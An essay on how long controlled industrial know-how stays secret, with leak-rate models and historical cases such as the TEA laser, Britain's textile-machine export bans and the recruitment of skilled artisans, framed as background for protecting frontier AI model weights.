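# How fast controlled industrial know-how has leaked, and what that implies for frontier AI model weights

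## What counts as a leak, and how is a leak rate measured?

A leak happens when industrial know-how, the knowledge people need to make a thing or make it work, reaches someone whom its holder has not authorised to have it. Governments and companies have tried for centuries to keep their most valuable know-how at home by banning the export of machines, forbidding skilled workers to emigrate, classifying designs and binding employees by contract. Few of these controls last forever, so the useful question is how long they last. That question now also applies to artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies hold models that rivals and foreign governments would like to have.

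### Objects, documents and people

Know-how can travel in an object, a document or a person. A bakery famous for its sourdough, for example, keeps its starter, the live culture that makes the dough rise, in a jar. A rival who steals a spoonful can feed it flour and water and bake with it indefinitely, without knowing how the bakery bred it. The recipe card lists quantities, times and temperatures. The head baker knows by touch when the dough is ready, but this isn't on the card because she has never managed to put it into words. A rival could get the jar, the card or the baker without the other two.

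The starter is embodied technology, know-how built into an object that its owner can use without knowing how to design it. The card holds codified knowledge, which can travel without its author. The baker's touch is tacit knowledge, a skill that people have not written down and usually pass on through practice or personal contact. Whatever the rival steals, he still needs an oven, flour and staff, which economists would call complementary inputs. Without them, he gains very little from the theft.

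The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, started from the observation that there are things we know but cannot tell. A cyclist may ride perfectly well with no idea, or quite a wrong idea, of how he keeps his balance. Polanyi allowed that close study can reveal some of the movements involved, but a learner who has mastered these fragments still has to find the knack of putting them together.

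Harry Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) gives a definition of tacit knowledge that can be used in a laboratory. It covers knowledge and abilities that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been, set out" in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This definition is broad because it includes things that could be written down but haven't been. Collins, a sociologist, lists tricks that an expert deliberately holds back, details the expert doesn't think to mention, things one has to point at or feel, habits whose importance nobody has noticed, and abilities, like speaking one's native language, that nobody can explain. An expert could write down the tricks at any time, and the unnoticed habits become codified once the science improves. Sometimes an engineer packages the whole procedure in a "turnkey" device that makes the skill unnecessary.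 A technique that is hard to steal when it is new may therefore become easy to steal within several years.

Collins's own case was a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck. A Moscow team had reported extraordinarily long times for about 20 years, and no Western laboratory came close to matching them until June 1999, when a Russian experimenter worked alongside a group in Glasgow. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists also doubted the Russian results, and some suspected the crystals were special.

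The AI terms fit this scheme imperfectly. The weights of a model, such as a chatbot, are a file containing a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file can be copied as perfectly as a document, but like the jar of starter, it can be used by someone who doesn't understand how it was made. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models have no file left to steal. The training recipe is the methods, settings and data choices that produced the weights. Some of it is in code and papers, and some is in the heads of the staff.

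Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's capability. The bakery's rival would do this by buying loaves and adjusting his own dough until his bread tasted the same. A guard on the kitchen door would not stop him, because the jar, the card and the baker never leave the kitchen.

### Three clocks for one secret

The time a technique takes to leak can be measured in at least three ways, all starting from its first use. Time to first escape ends when an outsider obtains an object, document or person that carries the technique. Time to working copy ends when an outsider makes the technique work. Time to parity ends when an outsider matches the originator's current performance, which has usually improved since first use. An escape does not always lead to a working copy. Americans in Philadelphia received a spinning mule, a cotton-spinning machine,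 but did not produce a working copy from it.

The history of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, shows how widely the times to first escape, first working copy and parity can differ. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build it. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one early in 1968 and kept it classified for two years. Most British physicists learned that it existed from a note in *New Scientist* on 22 January 1970, and the first journal article followed in June. The time to first escape was therefore two years, or nearly two and a half if only a document with technical detail counts. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, so the first working copy took about three and a half years at most. Parity is harder to date, but it took at most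 six years, because by the time Collins published in 1974 a British government laboratory had perfected its own design and know-how was flowing back across the Atlantic.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Collins later gave one reason in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

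The Canadians chose to announce their laser in 1970, so the release of that know-how should not be counted as a leak.

### The leak rate

The simplest model assumes that a secret which has held so far is equally likely to escape in each year to come. Call that leak rate λ. In a short interval dt the chance of a leak is λ·dt, and multiplying the chances of survival over t years gives

P(still held after t years) = exp(−λt)

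The probability that a secret is still kept falls to one half at t = ln2/λ, about 0.69/λ, which is the median life of a secret. The mean life, 1/λ, is longer because a few secrets last a very long time.

The estimate of λ is the number of leaks divided by the total number of secret-years, where a secret-year is one secret held for one year. Secrets that never leaked count toward the total for as long as anyone tracked whether they had leaked. Secrets that the holder gave up voluntarily also count. The TEA laser, for example, adds two secret-years and no leak.

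Suppose a historian knows of five secrets. Four leaked, after 2, 4, 5 and 9 years, which makes 20 secret-years. The fifth has been kept for 20 years and still hasn't leaked. Four leaks in 40 secret-years give λ = 0.1 and a median life of 6.9 years. If the historian had never heard of the fifth secret because it hadn't leaked, the estimate would be based on four leaks in 20 secret-years, which doubles the estimated leak rate to λ = 0.2 and halves the median life to 3.5 years.

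Any history compiled from famous leaks misses secrets that were kept, which inflates the leak rate, and more archive work only partly corrects this. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that people are still successfully keeping, however many there are. Undetected thefts cause the opposite error, because they are counted as secrets that held. This is a particular worry with files, because a thief who copies one leaves the original in place.

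Small samples also make λ uncertain. Most historical samples are about the size of one with four leaks in 40 secret-years, for which the usual 95 per cent interval for λ runs from about 0.03 to 0.26. That corresponds to a median life of between 3 and 25 years.

Expert opinion cannot replace a count of secrets kept and leaked. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and warned against relying on more than one year for anything vital. A mean of five years implies λ = 0.2, the same as the biased figure in the example above. The panel gave no tally of secrets to support its guess, and the cases it mentioned were well-known leaks, such as the Soviet penetration of wartime nuclear work. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War,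 argued the opposite in a 1948 speech. He said that the claim that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts", as quoted in Quist (1993), *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook by the classification officer Arvin Quist. His example was American work on detecting submarines with pulses, which stayed well hidden for years. Bush cited one secret and the panel cited several, but neither gave the total number of secrets needed to calculate a leak rate.

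The same gap weakens Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, an essay arguing that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years now come out much sooner. It cites the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the records of 22 million people. That breach adds to the count of leaks, but calculating a half-life also requires a count of secret-years, which is missing.

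A constant λ is also a simplification. The Defense Science Board noted that once a weapon enters service, many people learn about it and tight secrecy may no longer be realistic. A leak rate calculated over a technology's whole history therefore averages a lower rate during development with a higher rate later.

### Leak or independent invention?

A rival who has a technique may have stolen it or worked it out independently. Quist lists four ways in which a technical lead can end: the adversary discovers the technique independently, someone reveals it by accident, someone gives it away on purpose, or the holder declassifies it. Only the second and third are leaks. If the rates at which these events occur are constant and independent, they add. For example, if a secret has a leak rate of 0.1 per year and rivals would invent it themselves at the same rate, the combined rate is 0.2. The median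 containment window, the period during which only the originator and those it authorises have the capability, is then 3.5 years. Security measures that halve the leak rate extend this only to 4.6 years. A historian who knows only the date of the rival's first success can observe only the combined rate, and will attribute some independent discoveries to spying.

The TEA laser is an example. Collins says in a footnote that a British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced "double discharge" version no more than six months after the Canadians, who seem to have had it by the autumn of 1968. If so, two outsiders had roughly caught up by the spring of 1969, well before any announcement, and the six-year upper limit on the time to parity is far too high. Oddly, neither laboratory seems to have thought of the simpler first design.

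Some cases fall in between. A physicist who built helium-neon lasers told Collins that starting one took so much patience that nobody would believe in it without knowing that it worked: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A rival who learns that a thing is possible knows which line of research will pay off, even without instructions. The Defense Science Board thought this was the one kind of secret that nobody had ever kept, and gave the feasibility of the atomic bomb as an example. A rival who succeeds after such news has had some help, but there is no clean way to score it, so a historian can at best record what the rival had.

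### More holders, more leaks

The leak rate surely depends on how many people know the secret. In the appendix *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, Quist treats the chance of deliberate betrayal as proportional to that number. From publicly reported espionage cases, he put the chance at about one in 100,000 for each person with a security clearance. He thought the figure might be right to within a factor of ten, and did not give it as an annual rate. The estimate is useful because it also counts the people who never leaked. For careless talk, Quist assumes that conversations between colleagues grow with the number of pairs, so the risk of someone overhearing them rises with the square of the headcount. Doubling a project's staff would then quadruple that risk.

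The best-known attempt at a formula came from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to show that large conspiracies cannot stay hidden. In the model of Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, each of N people has a chance p per year of giving the secret away, by accident or on purpose. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this last quantity as the yearly rate, so the probability L that the secret is out after t years is

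L = 1 − exp(−t·[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term in brackets is λ. When pN is small, λ is approximately pN, so a secret with ten times as many holders lasts about a tenth as long. The formula is wrong for a group whose size changes, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced it with one that adds up the rate year by year. The original curves showed the chance that the secret had already been exposed falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible.

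Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each came out.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee syphilis experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensic scandal | 500 | 6 | 245 |

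The main criticism, which Hagen makes at length, is that all three secrets in the sample came out. Leaving out secrets that were kept pushes p up. Grimes conceded the possible bias but argued that other choices more than made up for it. In particular, Grimes counted everyone in an institution as a holder of the secret, which pushes p down. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, p for that case would be a hundred times higher. Hagen also objects to the headcounts, because an agency's size is a poor guide to how many people could have found out. The two errors push p in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either one is.

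The absolute numbers are therefore close to useless. For a secret with 500 holders, the lowest p in the table gives a median life of about 340 years and the highest gives six. Grimes and Quist also both assumed, without testing it, that λ is proportional to N. The table is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because secrets held by 500 people at the FBI and 30,000 at the NSA both lasted six years. Perhaps the number who really knew was similar in both places. For an industrial secret, N should count only the people who know enough of the technique to give it away, and they can be a small fraction of the workforce.

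## How long did Britain's export ban keep textile machines at home?

Britain banned the export of at least some kinds of textile machine from 1696 until 1843, and for most of that time separate laws also barred skilled workers from leaving. The most important machines still reached other countries. One took as little as four years and another took about 25, but the ban explains little of the difference.

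### The laws on machines

Parliament began with the knitting frame, a machine for making stockings. Under the *Taxation (No. 4) Act 1695*, anyone who put a frame or part of a frame aboard a ship for export after 1 May 1696 forfeited it and owed £40, half to the king and half to whoever brought the case. Parliament acknowledged in the act that exporters had already shipped several frames abroad in recent years and that foreigners were now making stockings on them.

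An act of 1749 extended the ban to tools for working wool and silk, and raised the fine to £200. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, later printed a summary of the penalties. A captain who knowingly took such tools on board owed £100, as did a customs officer who knowingly let them through, and the officer also lost his job. Recruiting a skilled worker to go abroad was punished with a £500 fine and a year in prison, so Parliament seems to have feared losing people more than tools.

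Parliament extended the ban to the cotton industry in 1774, just as machines were taking over cotton spinning. The 1749 act had let people ship tools to other British possessions, but the 1774 act covered exports to the American colonies too. This is clear because Parliament passed a law in 1775, catalogued by the American Revolution Institute as *An act to repeal so much of an act*, that made an exception for wool cards (brushes for combing fibres) bound for America.

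Parliament passed another textile act in 1781, one in 1782 that dealt with calico printing, and more in 1785 and 1786, mainly for the metal trades. By then, according to The Gazette, the law banned the export of any machine or tool for working cotton, iron or steel, or any part of one. It also banned the export of "any models or plans thereof", so it now covered codified knowledge as well as objects.

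In 1824 and 1825 Parliament repealed the laws against emigration and many of the old clauses on machines. But customs acts of 1825 and 1833 kept machinery exports under control until 1843 (Jeremy 1973, *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*). During those years the Board of Trade, the department responsible for commerce, licensed exceptions. It had apparently started before it had the power to, since the MP Joseph Hume complained in Parliament in June 1825 that it was already giving out licences "contrary to law" (Hansard). By 1843 steam engines and tools could be exported freely and cotton and woollen machinery could be exported under licence, but flax machinery could not be exported.

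William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, proposed removing what was left of the ban. The Commons backed him by 96 votes to 18 on 10 August 1843, and the Lords agreed later that month.

### Customs, consuls and insurers

The Board of Trade also coordinated enforcement. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concluded from its records that the policy became increasingly self-contradictory and unenforceable, despite officials' ingenuity.

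Smugglers had several easy ways around the ban. Garmon, in *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures*, describes exporters taking machines apart and labelling the pieces as farm equipment, hiding parts in bales of raw cotton, or shipping through Ireland, where the rules were looser. Six government departments shared responsibility for the restrictions and disagreed about definitions. An officer who found a suspicious part often couldn't tell whether it was illegal, because few drawings of textile machines were in print and many officials didn't know the latest designs.

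Even after customs seized machine parts, their owner could sometimes still export them. The 1749 act required customs to auction whatever they seized. In Hansard's *House Of Commons* report for 10 August 1843, Gladstone explained that officers could seize only certain parts, and since nobody else had any use for part of a machine, the original owner bought the parts back for a nominal sum and exported them. The Earl of Dalhousie told the Lords, as Hansard records, of a witness who said he could export Edinburgh Castle by sending it out in pieces. A customs official named Deane had told Parliament in 1824 that people evaded the law in numberless instances, and he still thought so 17 years later.

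*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog essay based on Jeremy's research, says that British diplomats could not consistently identify law-breakers overseas. The exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major British ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

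The price of that insurance is probably the best measure of how well the ban worked. The mathematician Charles Babbage reported in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that, according to an engineer named Galloway, it cost 30 to 40 per cent of a machine's value. An insurer who repaid the full value of a seized machine would lose money unless the premium was at least as high as the chance of seizure. So insurers must have expected customs to catch at most 30 to 40 per cent of insured shipments, and probably fewer, since they wanted a profit.

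The ban worked like a tax on foreign buyers. Gladstone said that foreign manufacturers who depended on smuggling used to pay about 50 per cent more for machines than British manufacturers did. After machine makers set up in Belgium, the gap fell to 20 or 30 per cent.

### When the four machines left

Spinning twists loose fibre into yarn, and weaving turns yarn into cloth. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny let one skilled worker spin many threads at once by hand. Richard Arkwright's water frame used water power to spin strong, coarse yarn, and children could tend it. Samuel Crompton's mule made finer yarn but needed a skilled adult. Edmund Cartwright's power loom wove cloth mechanically. The dates when these machines arrived abroad are best known for America.

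| Machine | First British use | First known in America | First working in America | Time to first escape | Time to working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | about 1764 | 1774, as an immigrant's knowledge | 1775 | about 10 years | about 11 years |
| Water frame | 1768 or 1769 | by 1789 | about 1790 | up to 20 years | about 21 years |
| Spinning mule | 1775 or 1779 | 1783 | after 1787 | 4 to 8 years | more than 8 years |
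| Power loom | 1785 | 1810–1811, as a design | by spring 1814 | about 25 years | about 29 years |

Several of these dates are open to dispute. Hargreaves didn't patent the jenny until 1770, and Rosenbloom (2002), in *Path Dependence and the Origins of Cotton Textile Manufacturing in New England*, counts from the patent, which cuts the lag to five years. The mule is usually dated to 1779, but an 1893 encyclopaedia entry reproduced in the University of South Florida's *The Mule* gives 1775 as the year Crompton finished it. It is also unclear when anyone in America first got a mule to work, though the Philadelphia region had several hundred mule spindles by 1820. The power loom's 29 years is the most misleading figure in the table, because Cartwright's loom of 1785 was barely usable. Counting from the Scottish inventor Robert Miller's 1796 patent gives 18 years.

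The dates are flawed, but they allow a rough estimate of the leak rate, λ. With the later British date for each machine, the four first escapes took about 60 machine-years in total, so λ is about 0.07 per year and the median time to first escape is about 10 years. With only four cases, the 95 per cent interval for that median runs from 5 to 38 years. For working copies, the mule counts as eight years without a success, giving three successes in about 69 machine-years and a median of 16 years. Both medians are probably too short for British machinery in general, because historians have been most interested in the machines that spread.

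Continental Europe was closer than America and got some of the machines sooner. The French government had been trying to obtain English textile methods for decades, largely through John Holker, a Lancashire-born Jacobite whose career ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes. The jenny seems to have reached France by about 1771 and the water frame by the mid-1780s, both before America had a working example. The mule reached what is now Belgium around 1800, when the Ghent manufacturer Lieven Bauwens set up machines he had smuggled out of England. These dates are less certain than the American ones, but they suggest that the machines first got out of Britain sooner than the table implies.

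### The mule that went back to England

In 1783 Joseph Hague, an English immigrant to Philadelphia, acquired several carding and spinning machines, probably smuggled out of Liverpool. One was called "Hallwood". Jeremy concluded that this must have been a spinning mule, because Crompton's machine was first known as the Hall-i'-th'-Wood wheel, after his home. If so, a mule had crossed the Atlantic only about four years after Crompton finished the first one.

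Hague knew how to build a jenny, but that wasn't enough for him to assemble the mule. He had sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, built the first known jenny in Philadelphia within about a year, and received £15 from Pennsylvania for it. The imported machines stayed in Philadelphia until 1787 and then went back to England.

Hague gave a different account in *Joseph Hague to John Adams, 13 May 1790*, a letter to the vice president of the United States. He wrote that he had left the machines with someone in Philadelphia while he was away, and that some British people had contrived to get them and send them back to Britain. He didn't mention any trouble assembling them, but he was asking Adams for help with a patent, so he had good reason to leave this out. Both accounts could easily be true, since someone holding machines that nobody could assemble would probably sell them cheaply.

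The letter also suggests that the John Hague whom Pennsylvania paid £100 in 1788 was Joseph's brother. Jeremy was unsure whether John and Joseph were the same man. Joseph wrote that the citizens of Philadelphia had hired his brother, who had learned the trade in England, to build a carding engine and a spinning machine. Philadelphia therefore got working machines from a man who knew how to make them, soon after it lost the ones nobody could assemble.

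The loss alarmed local manufacturers, who asked the state for an export ban of their own. In March 1788 Pennsylvania passed a two-year ban on removing machines that smugglers had probably brought in.

Jeremy concludes that an informed mechanic was essential when a technology was new to a country. Once local people had adopted a machine, they could pick up later improvements from drawings, models or examples.

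### Lowell and the power loom

Customs officers could not seize what a visitor remembered, so Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, was able to get the power loom without importing a machine. He spent several years in Scotland and carefully observed British textile technology. Jeremy dates his acquisition of the loom's design to 1810–1811 and counts it among the most effective industrial espionage in Britain's early mills. Many mill owners tried to prevent such observation by closing their doors to strangers. An American who visited a Leeds woollen mill in 1825 found it laid out defensively, as he thought most such mills were.

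It took Lowell about four more years to produce cloth. In 1813 he and a small group of Boston businessmen founded the Boston Manufacturing Company to spin and weave cotton in a single factory. He built a satisfactory loom with Paul Moody, a skilled mechanic. Rosenbloom dates the company's first cloth to 1815.

Lowell's loom was not a copy of a British one. He wanted to weave just one product, a heavy, plain sheeting made from coarse yarn. Coarse yarn can take more strain than fine yarn, so he didn't need the complicated gearing that varied the speed of the batten, the part that beats each new thread into place. Rosenbloom thinks power weaving developed more or less in parallel in Britain and the United States. Little evidence survives of how Lowell's ideas developed, so it's hard to say how much he took from British looms and how much he and Moody invented. Just knowing that a machine could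 weave may have helped him a great deal, as knowing that helium-neon lasers could work helped the physicists who built them.

A clearer and possibly earlier leak occurred in Philadelphia. In the spring of 1814, a local spinning firm looking for power looms learned of three in the city. One belonged to Thomas Siddall and had a device that stopped the batten when the shuttle jammed. An English engineer then in Philadelphia recognised the device as the one Robert Miller had patented in 1796. Siddall had English cousins and moved among immigrant families from Lancashire, which is probably how the design reached him. Lowell is much more famous because his company later changed the American industry.

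### Drawings, models or a "pattern machine"?

Two parliamentary committees reviewing the export laws in 1824 and 1825 heard conflicting evidence about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. The London engineers, led by the toolmaker Henry Maudslay, said that the French could copy the improved textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester, Glasgow and Norfolk strongly disagreed. They thought that even a model was not enough for a perfect copy, and that the French would need a full-size "pattern machine". William Fairbairn, a Manchester millwright, took a position in between, saying that the French had already obtained English machines but "have failed in setting them to work".

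Jeremy explains the split by what each group had built. London engineers had made hardly any textile machinery. Maudslay had developed precision tools for cutting metal, and someone who owned such tools could make an accurate part from a drawing. Machine building around Manchester relied more on handicraft, so a drawing left out much of what the maker needed to know. Jeremy thinks Maudslay probably overestimated foreign rivals, at least until they acquired his tools, by assuming they could do what he could.

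This is persuasive, but the witnesses also had money at stake. Engineers who wanted to sell abroad said that drawings were enough to copy a machine, which would make the export ban pointless, while mill owners said that a copyist needed a full-size machine, in which case the ban protected them. One Norfolk manufacturer did at least act on his belief that copying was hard. He let foreigners into his factory, "with caution", because he thought a good look at the complicated machinery would discourage them from trying to copy it.

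The earlier American cases don't fully support either side. Drawings of simple machines were available. Christopher Tully, who built a jenny in Philadelphia, published an engraving of it in a local magazine in 1775 as *A New invented Machine for Spinning of Wool or Cotton*. Skilled people could also build from models. Garmon quotes Henry Wansey, an English clothier who visited a New York cotton mill in 1794 and found improved water frames that the mill had built on site from British models. But the mill also had 12 or 14 workmen from Manchester. Hague failed even though he had a full-size mule, which was what the Manchester manufacturers thought a copyist would need.

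Jeremy's explanation implies that as precision tools spread, builders could rely less on manual skill and more on good drawings. Maudslay's view of France may therefore have been wrong in 1824 but correct a generation later.

### Did the ban slow anything down?

The water frame is the best evidence that the ban kept textile machines at home. Written descriptions of Arkwright's machine were unavailable and exporting the machine itself was illegal, so Rosenbloom argues that Americans could get it only by recruiting someone who knew how to build it. William Almy and Moses Brown, two Rhode Island merchants, bought several machines based on Arkwright's designs but could hardly get them to work until they hired Samuel Slater, an English immigrant, in 1789. With free trade in machinery, they could presumably have ordered a water frame from Lancashire, along with someone to set it up.

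Even here, the ban can't account for the whole 21 years. Britain and America were at war for about eight of them. The jenny, which the law covered just as strictly from 1774, was running in Philadelphia by 1775. It was simple enough for an immigrant to build from memory, so nobody had to ship one.

The mule is a better test of whether access was the obstacle. A mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, before America had a single working water frame. If access to machines had determined what Americans used, the mule should have had a head start. By 1790 British mills had nearly 700,000 spindles on mules and only 310,000 on water frames. But of the 5,728 spindles that Jeremy could identify by type in the Philadelphia region in 1820, only 820 were on mules. Rosenbloom attributes the mule's small share to a shortage of skilled adult workers in America, since a mule needed one, while children could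 run a water frame.

Americans who had the machines struggled to make money from them. The Beverly Cotton Manufactory in Massachusetts, founded in 1787, had four jennies, an Arkwright-type carding machine and an English weaver in charge. Despite a tax exemption and a state subsidy, it closed within a few years because it kept losing money. In 1807 the United States had about 8,000 spindles, while Britain had millions. The cloth produced in New England that year was worth about 8 per cent as much as the cloth imported from Britain.

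In December 1807 the American government's embargo cut off nearly all trade with Europe, and war with Britain followed in 1812. Cloth became expensive and raw cotton cheap. Investors in New England and the Mid-Atlantic states incorporated five textile companies from 1800 to 1807, 18 in 1809, and 105 in 1814. American mills used 1,000 bales of cotton in 1805 and 90,000 in 1815. When peace brought British cloth back, the number of new companies fell sharply. Britain's export ban was in force throughout, so it can't have been what was holding the industry back in 1807. Slater's success had already given Americans a machine they could build and run, but they lacked protection from British competition.

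On the Continent, the ban mostly raised the price of machinery, which had little effect on the cost of cloth. Opponents of repeal themselves estimated that machinery made up no more than 5 per cent of the value of the goods it produced. If so, even a 50 per cent surcharge on the machines added at most 2.5 per cent to the cost of the goods. The ban on flax machinery, which was still in force, did not keep it out of France either. Gladstone said that many linen and flax manufacturers there were using English-made machines.

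The ban probably delayed the water frame in America by some years and made machines more expensive in Europe, but wages, war and the size of the market mattered more. The ban's effect is hard to measure because we can't compare it with what would have happened under free exports, and the surcharge on smuggled machines doesn't reflect the effect on mills that never found a smuggler.

### The argument over repeal

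Babbage thought the ban sacrificed machine makers for the imagined benefit of machine users. In support, he cited a parliamentary committee's report, which had concluded that foreigners would not compete seriously with Britain's main industries even with equally good machines. According to the passage he quotes, foreigners lacked capital, and manufacturers on the Continent had low social standing. On this view, machines were only one of the inputs these industries needed, and Britain would keep its lead in the others.

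Gladstone also argued that machinery was improving too quickly for foreign buyers to catch up. In the depression of 1841 and 1842, someone opened a new factory in Bolton because of a slight improvement in machinery, while mills with machines only a little older had to close. A British manufacturer near the machine maker would always get the newest model first, so a foreigner who bought last year's machine would have a working machine but still be behind. Henry Labouchere, a former President of the Board of Trade, said more bluntly that Britain could export either machines or the mechanics who made them.

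The manufacturers had serious arguments for keeping the ban. In 1825 the people of Nottingham petitioned Parliament to keep it, arguing that exclusive possession of the machines gave Britain an immense advantage. If machines could leave, they said, the manufacturers would have to leave with them. In 1843 Charles Hindley, the MP for the spinning town of Ashton, denied that smuggling was unstoppable. He said that machine makers could be required to register every machine they built, and that their workmen always knew which orders were for export. He also thought it unfair to expose mills to more foreign competition while the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on grain, kept food expensive for their workers.

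The sharpest objection to repeal came from Earl Stanhope in the Lords, who could not see how two of the government's arguments could both be true. The government said that repeal would do no harm because machines were already leaving in any quantity people liked, and that repeal would bring British machine makers a great deal of new business.

Both claims can be true if the ban worked like a tax. Smuggled machines got through, but at a price that sent many buyers elsewhere. Belgian machine makers exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 worth in 1838, a boom year, and Gladstone blamed the ban for their rise. Evidence from the licensing years supports him. When Britain relaxed the rules on cotton machinery, makers in Zurich stopped building it, and Belgian makers complained that British firms were taking their business.

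A group of British machine makers told Gladstone that relaxing the export ban would bring at least £300,000 of orders to Lancashire. If the ban stayed, they expected no more than a tenth of that, much of it for models of machines. Foreign workshops would presumably copy the models and build the rest of the machines themselves.

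## Did bans on the emigration of skilled workers hold?

Britain made it a crime in 1719 to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and repealed the law in 1824. The ban made recruiting harder and may have reduced emigration, but it didn't stop the few workers needed to carry a technique abroad. Venice, Saxony and France also tried to keep their craftsmen from leaving, sometimes with much harsher methods. Venice kept the making of its best glass to itself for about a century, and Saxony did the same with porcelain for eleven years.

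### Punishing the recruiter

Parliament passed the first British law on the emigration of skilled workers in response to John Law, a Scottish financier who had risen to power in France. According to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023), a history of British workers on the Continent, Law recruited 200 to 300 people from Britain, including wives and apprentices. The act, usually dated 1718, covered workers in wool and metal, clockmakers, watchmakers and "any other artificer". Anyone convicted of enticing one of them abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. A second offence meant a year in prison and whatever fine the court chose.

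The 1749 act set penalties of £500 for each worker enticed abroad and a year in prison, and doubled both for repeat offenders. It also protected Irish manufactures and added cotton, silk and mohair to the trades listed by name. In 1782 Parliament passed a similar law for calico printers and the people who made their printing blocks and plates. In 1785 the Irish Parliament set a £500 fine and a year in prison for enticing away textile workers. Jeremy notes that a British act of 1799 extended the ban to coal miners.

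The law treated the emigrants themselves differently. If a court found that a worker had agreed to go abroad, it could demand a financial guarantee that he would stay, and jail him until he gave it. Once he was working abroad, a British diplomat could order him home. If he didn't return within six months, he lost his right to inherit in Britain, forfeited all his property there and became an alien. Losing property was a serious threat to a man with land, but less so to the many journeymen who owned little besides their tools.

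The title of the 1749 law, *An Act for the effectual punishing of persons convicted of seducing artificers*, shows that Parliament's priority was punishing recruiters. Recruiters were easier to catch than emigrants because they had to approach strangers, make promises and hand over money, and any of those strangers could inform on them, whereas an emigrant only had to board a ship. About 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, and Bensimon points out that port officials could hardly tell which of them were skilled. Threatening to prosecute artisans who had already left also gave them a reason not to return.

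Customs officers at the ports relied on an oath, which emigrants could swear falsely. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked how he got out of England with his tools. He answered with the poet Samuel Butler's line that the man who imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it for convenience. Jeremy found few other documented cases of such perjury, but emigrants who lied under oath would rarely have recorded it.

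Recruiters risked arrest and trial. The British authorities arrested workers on their way to join Michael Alcock, a Birmingham button maker who had moved to France, and arrested his wife too. In 1799 a court tried Lieven Bauwens, who smuggled spinning mules to Ghent, and his British associates for recruiting workers. The prosecution said the defendants had told the workers they were going to Hamburg, when the real destination was France.

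Adam Smith attacked these laws in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations*. He thought they sacrificed the liberty of the subject to "the futile interests of our merchants and manufacturers". He noticed that the same manufacturers limited the number of apprentices to keep down the number of people at home who knew their trades.

### Three men who carried techniques abroad

The French government employed John Holker, a former partner in a Manchester cloth-finishing business, to obtain English textile methods. Holker had joined the Jacobite rising of 1745, been captured, and escaped from Newgate prison to France. In 1751 the French government secretly sent him back to England to recruit craftsmen and collect tools and cloth samples (Styles, 2022, *Textile Samples and Industrial Espionage in the 18th century*).

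The most detailed account of the recruiting is a lecture by the historian J. R. Harris, published in French in *John Holker* (Harris 2007). Holker had 7,000 livres and spent three months in England. His mother found willing workers around Manchester, some of them relatives, and his wife ran a lodging house for them on the way to Rouen. He brought 25 workers and their families to France, choosing people who together could prepare cotton, build and work looms, and build and run the heavy presses that gave cloth its finish. An English textile worker who spoke French came as interpreter. The first workshops were running by 1754, about three years after the mission. The French state paid each English worker a pension on top of his wages. He kept the pension if he fell ill, and it passed to his widow.

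Holker then wrote the French government a guide to recruiting more workers from Britain. He warned that any British merchant who agreed to recruit them would charge a great deal because of the legal risk. He thought it cheaper and safer to send an English worker already employed in France, who could choose the right people, sign contracts with them and stay with them until they arrived. He preferred Catholics, who he believed would come more willingly and were likelier to stay, and he suggested giving bachelors a dowry to marry Frenchwomen. His advice suggests that the ban on recruiting worked like the ban on machines, by raising the price of getting around it.

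Samuel Slater emigrated without needing a recruiter. He had spent seven years in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's system, and had risen to overseer. Jeremy says that he decided to leave after a newspaper reported Pennsylvania's £100 payment to John Hague, and the law against enticing workers could not stop such reports. Slater left England in 1789, aged 21, disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*, and he carried the design in his memory.

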